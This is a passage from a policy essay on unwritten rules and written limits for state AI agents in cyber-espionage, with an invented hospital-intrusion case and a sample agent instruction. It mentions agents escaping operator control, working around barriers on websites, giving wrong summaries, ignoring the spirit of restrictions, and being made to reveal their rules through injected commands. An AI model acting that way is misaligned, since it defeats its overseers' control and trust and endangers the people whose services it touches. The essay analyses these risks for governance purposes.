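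The argument for clearer signals is convincing for drones that meet repeatedly in the open, where each side can watch the other's course, but it is much weaker for agents inside networks. The defender sees only part of what the agent did, and the state that sent it holds the complete log, which it could alter or leave things out of. That state may also be unwilling to share an accurate log, because a log proving that the agent had made a mistake could also reveal how it got in. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "signaling paradox", in which revealing a cyber capability to deter a rival also lets the rival defend against it. Rivals also can't count on consistent behaviour yet, given how often models changed their answers in Jensen and colleagues' nuclear benchmark.

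### A collection agent in a hospital

Suppose state A sends an agent to copy letters from the health ministry of its rival, state B. The ministry shares a login system with a large hospital, and the agent mistakes the hospital for a regional office and enters its network, which nobody in A wanted. The details are invented, but each step could follow from weaknesses that agents have already shown.

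| Hours after entry | What happens | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the hospital with a stolen ministry password | It has reached a "regional office" | Nothing |
| 1 | Its scans freeze the server that delivers test results | One machine is responding slowly | The hospital has a software fault |
| 3 | The hospital sends ambulances elsewhere | Nothing new, because the officer on duty has not read the report | Someone has broken in, probably criminals |
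| 6 | The officer sees patient records and stops the agent | It was an accident, but the harm is unclear | The tools match an earlier break-in at the ministry |
| 9 | The agent's hidden way back in is still there | B may find it | The intruder has gone quiet, but could return |
| 24 | The server works again, and one patient has had late treatment | B suspects a state | A is the likeliest culprit, but another state may use the same model |

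Three hours in, the greatest danger is that B's defences will automatically counterattack the computer the agent appears to be using, which could belong to a university in a third country. B doesn't yet know enough to punish anyone, so it would do better to disconnect the intruder, restore the server and keep the evidence.

At six hours, A knows that this was an accident and B doesn't, much as in Payne's games, where only the side that had an accident knew about it. If A gives in to the temptation to have the agent erase its traces, the further commands could damage more machines, and the deletions would look like a cover-up if B noticed them. If A stops the agent and says nothing, B will find the backdoor and may take it for pre-positioning.

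A is most likely to preserve the rule by privately warning B within the next few hours. It could use a channel between the two intelligence services to list the accounts and machines the agent touched and explain how to remove its access. A would probably lose its access to the health ministry as well. That loss would make the warning more believable, because a state preparing to attack the hospital would want to keep its way in. If A feared a public admission, it could send the details through a neutral government without saying whose agent it was. B would probably guess, but neither A nor B would have to acknowledge it.

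B then has to show that hospitals are off limits without turning ordinary espionage into a reason for conflict. It could protest privately about the hospital, leave the ministry's letters out of the complaint, and expel a few of A's intelligence officers. A should accept the expulsions without expelling anyone in return. If B did nothing, A's service, or an agent that later learned from the record, might conclude that B tolerates intrusions into hospitals. If B disabled one of A's hospitals in return, it would break the limit it wanted to protect.

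The incident may not stay secret, because doctors, ambulance crews and the patient's family already know that something went wrong. If the patient dies, B's government will probably have to explain why. It can still publicly say that it is punishing A for losing control of an operation where lives were at risk, and choose a penalty that fits that charge. A's early warning would help B's officials argue against treating the death as a deliberate attack.

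The warning would matter much less if the same agent entered another hospital a month later. A would have kept using the agent despite knowing about the fault, so B would have good reason to respond more harshly even if the second intrusion was also an accident.

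## Can unwritten rules be written into AI agents, and should they be?

State A could have told its agent to stay out of hospitals, but that instruction alone would not have protected the hospital, because the agent believed it was in a regional office. Writing rules down is still an obvious way to get agents to follow them, since GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well in NormGym when researchers stated the norm as when it had to infer one. Even with the norm stated, the model failed about one test in ten in NormGym's simple settings. A state that writes a rule down also loses some of what makes unwritten rules useful.

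### What a state loses by writing a rule down

Officials can agree on a limit without agreeing on exactly what it covers. One department may think that a ban on disrupting power grids also covers the companies that maintain them, while another may not, and neither has to raise the matter until a case comes up. Whoever writes an agent's instructions has to settle the question in advance. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* describes a similar difficulty with published principles. The norms that apply depend heavily on the operation, so developers and operators are unsure what responsible use requires.

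A written order also makes an operation harder to deny. If a document listing a rival's ministries as permitted targets leaked, it would amount to an admission and make it harder for officials to claim that the agent had acted on its own. Citizens may see that as an advantage, since that excuse lets officials escape blame for things they ordered.

States also lose some room to adjust. Rivals revise unwritten rules by acting differently and watching what happens, but agents will keep to their old limits until someone changes their instructions. This is probably the smallest of the losses, because a government can change an instruction in an hour, while a spy service may need years to change its habits.

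Leaks are more serious. The instructions for the NSA's hacking tools became public, and an agent's could too. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how attackers hide commands in documents or web pages, which an agent may obey when it reads them. A rival could use this to make an agent reveal its rules. If the rules listed what the agent would not touch, such as hospitals, the rival could move its weapons files to a hospital's server. If they set out how much theft a defending agent would tolerate, the rival would know how much it could steal before the agent responded.

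An example with invented numbers shows when that knowledge matters. Suppose a defending agent retaliates once a rival has entered more than a certain number of servers, and the rival thinks the limit is equally likely to be two or ten. There are ten servers worth entering, each worth 1 unit to the rival. Entering two is safe and gains the rival 2 units. Entering all ten gains it 10 − C/2 units on average, where C is the harm the rival suffers from retaliation.

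| Cost of retaliation to the rival (C) | If the limit stays secret | If the limit leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The rival enters two servers | The rival enters as many as the limit allows |
| 12 | The rival enters all ten, with a 50% chance of retaliation | The rival enters as many as the limit allows |

When retaliation would be very damaging, a rival that doesn't know a state's limit is cautious, and a leak can only encourage it to go further. When retaliation would be less damaging, the rival is tempted to gamble, and leaking the limit prevents a clash. A state with a strict limit therefore has reason to announce it, while a state that would tolerate a lot has reason to keep quiet.

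This suggests writing down what a state's own agents may not do, and leaving decisions about retaliation to people. But a defending agent still has to act quickly. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, suggests that governments authorise such agents in advance for limited kinds of action, such as blocking connections, cancelling passwords and isolating systems. Entering an adversary's or a third country's systems would need separate government permission. If those instructions leaked, a rival would learn little that it could not have guessed.

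### Four kinds of limit

The simplest instruction rules out certain types of target. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in July 2026, call for red lines around civilian critical infrastructure, hospitals and the systems that control nuclear weapons. These red lines overlap with several of Interface's red flags. Schelling thought tacit limits must differ in kind from the alternatives, and these do, so a rival has a fair chance of recognising them. But the agent has to identify what kind of system it has entered. Csernatoni and Pawlak also warn that agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, may use any route that works and ignore the spirit of a restriction. Separate software should therefore enforce a prohibition where it can, for example by blocking the network addresses of known hospitals, although this protects only the hospitals on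 the blocklist.

Limits on spread and duration require much less understanding. A counter can stop an agent at its twentieth machine, whatever that machine does. *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that agents could escape their operators' control and become impossible to shut down. Giving an agent permission that expires automatically would be safer than relying on an order to stop. However, the number of machines is a poor measure of harm, because a single machine can run a power station.

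A person can make judgements that a counter cannot, but only a limited number of them. The Artex agents issued about 1,500 commands an hour. If one in a hundred needed approval, officers would face 15 decisions an hour. At the two to ten minutes that a reviewer took in Anthropic's example, each hour's decisions would take between half an hour and two and a half hours to review, so one operation would need up to three officers. The list of choices that require approval therefore has to be short. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) propose explicit thresholds at which a person must intervene, along with records that let others audit the system's actions. Sensible thresholds would include any step that the agent cannot undo and any move into another organisation's network.

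All of these depend on somebody having foreseen the problem. A standing instruction to stop and ask when a case is unclear can cover problems nobody foresaw, if the agent notices that the case is unclear. It may not, since Claude sometimes worked around barriers on real websites instead of stopping. Commanders could make this worse by judging agents on how much they collect, because an agent that stops to ask collects less.

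### A sample rule

The four kinds of limit fail in different circumstances, so it makes sense to combine them. An instruction for the agent in the energy ministry might read:

> Copy correspondence about energy policy from the ministry's mail and document servers. Do not enter, scan or change any system that treats patients, controls weapons, or supplies electricity, water or fuel, even if a ministry password opens it. Enter no more than 20 machines. Get written approval before you leave the ministry's network or install a way to return. If you cannot tell what a system does or who depends on it, leave it alone and ask. Treat silence as a refusal. After 14 days, or as soon as any service slows or fails, stop and report everything you have touched.

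The rule is easy to apply when the agent finds a ministry password that opens a computer labelled as part of the grid's control room. The agent has a plain order to stay out of this computer, which it might otherwise rank as the most valuable in the network.

The ministry's mail server is a borderline case because it also delivers fault alarms to engineers at the grid company. It does not supply electricity, but copying thousands of letters at once could slow the alarms. The agent knows that people outside the ministry depend on the server but may not know how much. Under the instruction, it must ask the officer in that situation, and the officer may approve slow copying at night. The officer needs to see the list of connected systems, because agents' summaries can be wrong, as Claude's were in 2025. The rule will also produce many unnecessary questions, since most servers have some link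 to a service that matters. An officer who has already approved forty requests may stop reading them carefully.

Suppose, as a novel case, that the ministry has its own AI agent, which reads the same mailbox and orders extra fuel when a power station requests it. When the intruder opens a request, the mailbox marks it as read, so the ministry's agent skips it and the power station runs short of fuel. The intruder has entered one permitted server, installed nothing and has no reason to think the case is unclear. Its orders would stop it only once the electricity supply had begun to fail, and it might not notice even then.

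Adding a purpose might help, such as "These limits exist so that nobody loses a service because of this operation." The intruder might then check what else used the mailbox. But an agent that reasons from purposes can also use the purpose to justify breaking a prohibition, for instance by deciding that a brief look at the control room will harm nobody. The instruction should therefore let the purpose add restrictions and never remove them. Researchers could test the clause by running the same agent with and without it on cases that the rule's author had not seen.

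The agent still cannot tell from any of this how the rival will react to the fuel shortage. If no state has yet disrupted another's agents in this way, there is no rule to write down, and the two governments will have to work one out.

### From ships to software

Governments have turned some unwritten limits into written ones before. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships routinely harassed each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. The agreement barred captains from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Ships that shadowed others had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision, but the agreement gave no distance in metres, which left captains some judgement. It did not limit how many ships or weapons either side had. Officers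 from the two navies met regularly to review incidents, and the agreement survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But it could not settle deeper disputes, such as the one over the right to pass through Soviet waters, which led Soviet ships to deliberately bump two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988.

In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, specialists in military technology, proposed an autonomous incidents agreement based on this model. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and other vehicles behave when they meet a rival's. The idea suits these vehicles well because both sides can watch an encounter and discuss it afterwards.

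It suits agents in networks much less well, because the two navies sailed openly, whereas a spy service would have to admit that it was inside a ministry before it could discuss how its agent had behaved there. A version for networks could still keep the private review. Each side might tell the other which services its agents had damaged and how to repair them, without saying what the agents had been looking for. Intelligence services have used private lines for complaints before, such as the Gavrilov channel.

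States would also struggle to check one another's agents. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives an example from the treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors measured neutrons to tell them apart. AI has no comparable test. One government could show another its agents' instructions, but could not prove that the agents were running on them. The naval agreement largely avoided this problem because it covered conduct that the other side could see. An agreement about agents would probably work best if it also covered what the other side could see, such as damage to hospitals, instead of the wording of instructions.

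### What states have agreed so far

Progress at the United Nations is slow. *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), a September study by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines what talks on military AI could learn from the work on cyber norms, including about accountability and confidence-building. The eleven cyber norms are a mixed precedent, since the same wording applied to agents would still permit dormant access to a power grid. Pawlak stresses in *A UN Effect?* (2026) that agreeing on the norms makes no one safer until governments put them into practice. For agents, that means someone has to turn "critical infrastructure" into a list that software can check.

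In June 2026 diplomats in Geneva held the first informal UN exchanges on military AI, but GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) predicts that great powers' reluctance will make joint norms difficult. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* reports that governments hesitate to accept even a definition of autonomous weapons, in case it restricts their forces. Defining agents would also be difficult, since *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) notes that agentic AI has no universally accepted definition.

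The most relevant recent agreement is between the United States and China. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American announcement uses the term "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning.

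Bessent's description fits a model escaping from a laboratory better than it fits a spying operation. In the campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025, the model was American and the operators apparently worked for China, so it is unclear which government would have had to warn the other. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

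Control of nuclear weapons may be the easiest place to agree. The United States and Britain committed in 2022 to keeping people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* called this an easy starting point, although Russia and China had not made the same commitment. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together.

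| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea agreement | Signed in 1972 | American and Soviet (now Russian) ships and aircraft, with no provision for AI agents |
| Eleven UN cyber norms | Agreed, but voluntary | State conduct in cyberspace, with no ban on espionage |
| Human control of nuclear use | Affirmed by the American and Chinese presidents in 2024, but not binding | Decisions to use nuclear weapons |
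| EU AI Act | Law since 2024 | Many civilian uses, but no system used only for military or national-security purposes |
| White House memorandum of August 2026 | American policy | Surveillance of foreign criminal groups by approved companies, with written permission for every operation |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreed in September 2026, with key details unpublished in mid-November | AI risks and incidents |
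| Carnegie red lines and political approval | Proposed in July 2026 | Autonomous cyber operations |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Proposed in 2021 | Encounters between uncrewed military vehicles |

None of the measures that states have adopted tells an intelligence service what its agents may do inside a rival's network.

### Should an agent keep a bad rule?

Some of the rules that rivals keep are hard to defend, though the argument so far has assumed that an agent ought to keep them too. The silence over Korea hid from Americans and Russians that their governments were fighting each other. The understanding about spheres of influence, as Keal describes it, left Hungarians and Czechoslovaks under a domination they had not accepted. In cyberspace, major powers have not blacked out one another's cities, but weaker states have had no such protection. An agent that learned the limits only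 from behaviour and sanctions would learn that it could safely attack Ukraine's power grid. Normative competence does not prevent this, because the group whose rules the agent learns can permit terrible things.

AI agents might also make such rules last longer. People sometimes end an arrangement by refusing to take part or by revealing it. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that showed American governments had misled the public. No government would knowingly deploy an agent that might do the same. If thousands of agents follow an old rule, their conduct is also new evidence that the rule exists, and other agents may learn from it.

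The usual reply is that uncontrolled escalation would be worse. If Washington had broadcast the Russian voices it intercepted, voters would have had their debate, but perhaps during a wider war with a nuclear power, in which Korea would have suffered first. This is a good defence of the restraint over Korea, which depended on both governments' silence. It works poorly for spheres of influence, because that supposed rule probably added little safety compared with what Hungarians lost. Anyone who defends a rule this way should have to show that the rule itself lowers the risk of war, and that a less harmful rule would not do as well.

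What the rule requires of an agent also matters. An agent can leave a power station alone without deceiving anyone, but it takes part in deception if it helps hide a war from a parliament or writes false reports about it. A government could program its agents to observe limits on attack and reserve decisions about concealment for officials who may later have to answer for them. It could not always separate the two, since an agent that protects a secret channel is also concealing something.

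Somebody then has to choose which rules the agents follow. Intelligence officers know the existing limits best, but they also benefit most from secrecy. Csernatoni and Pawlak want politicians to approve high-risk deployments on the basis of a written risk assessment, rather than leave the decision to operators or rely on a company's promises. Legislators can take part without making everything public. American law already requires presidents to tell at least a few congressional leaders about covert action. Those leaders could also review the agents' instructions, although they could not tell voters what they had read.

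Companies that make the models have some influence, but it may not last. In February 2026 the American defence secretary demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or domestic mass surveillance, and the defence department declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI received a military contract within hours, as Csernatoni and Pawlak recount. A company can keep its own model out of an operation, but the government can carry on if it has another supplier. Voters also did not choose the company's limits, however sensible those limits were.

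Smaller states have no say in any of these decisions, though their hospitals and power stations may be the easiest to attack. A public minimum standard would protect them better than private understandings between great powers. It might forbid agents to disrupt hospitals, electricity or water anywhere, including in countries that cannot retaliate. Governments could still keep their more detailed instructions secret. Any government can impose this standard on its own agents without waiting for a treaty. If its rivals did not follow, the only advantage it would give up is the ability to use agents to disrupt these services.
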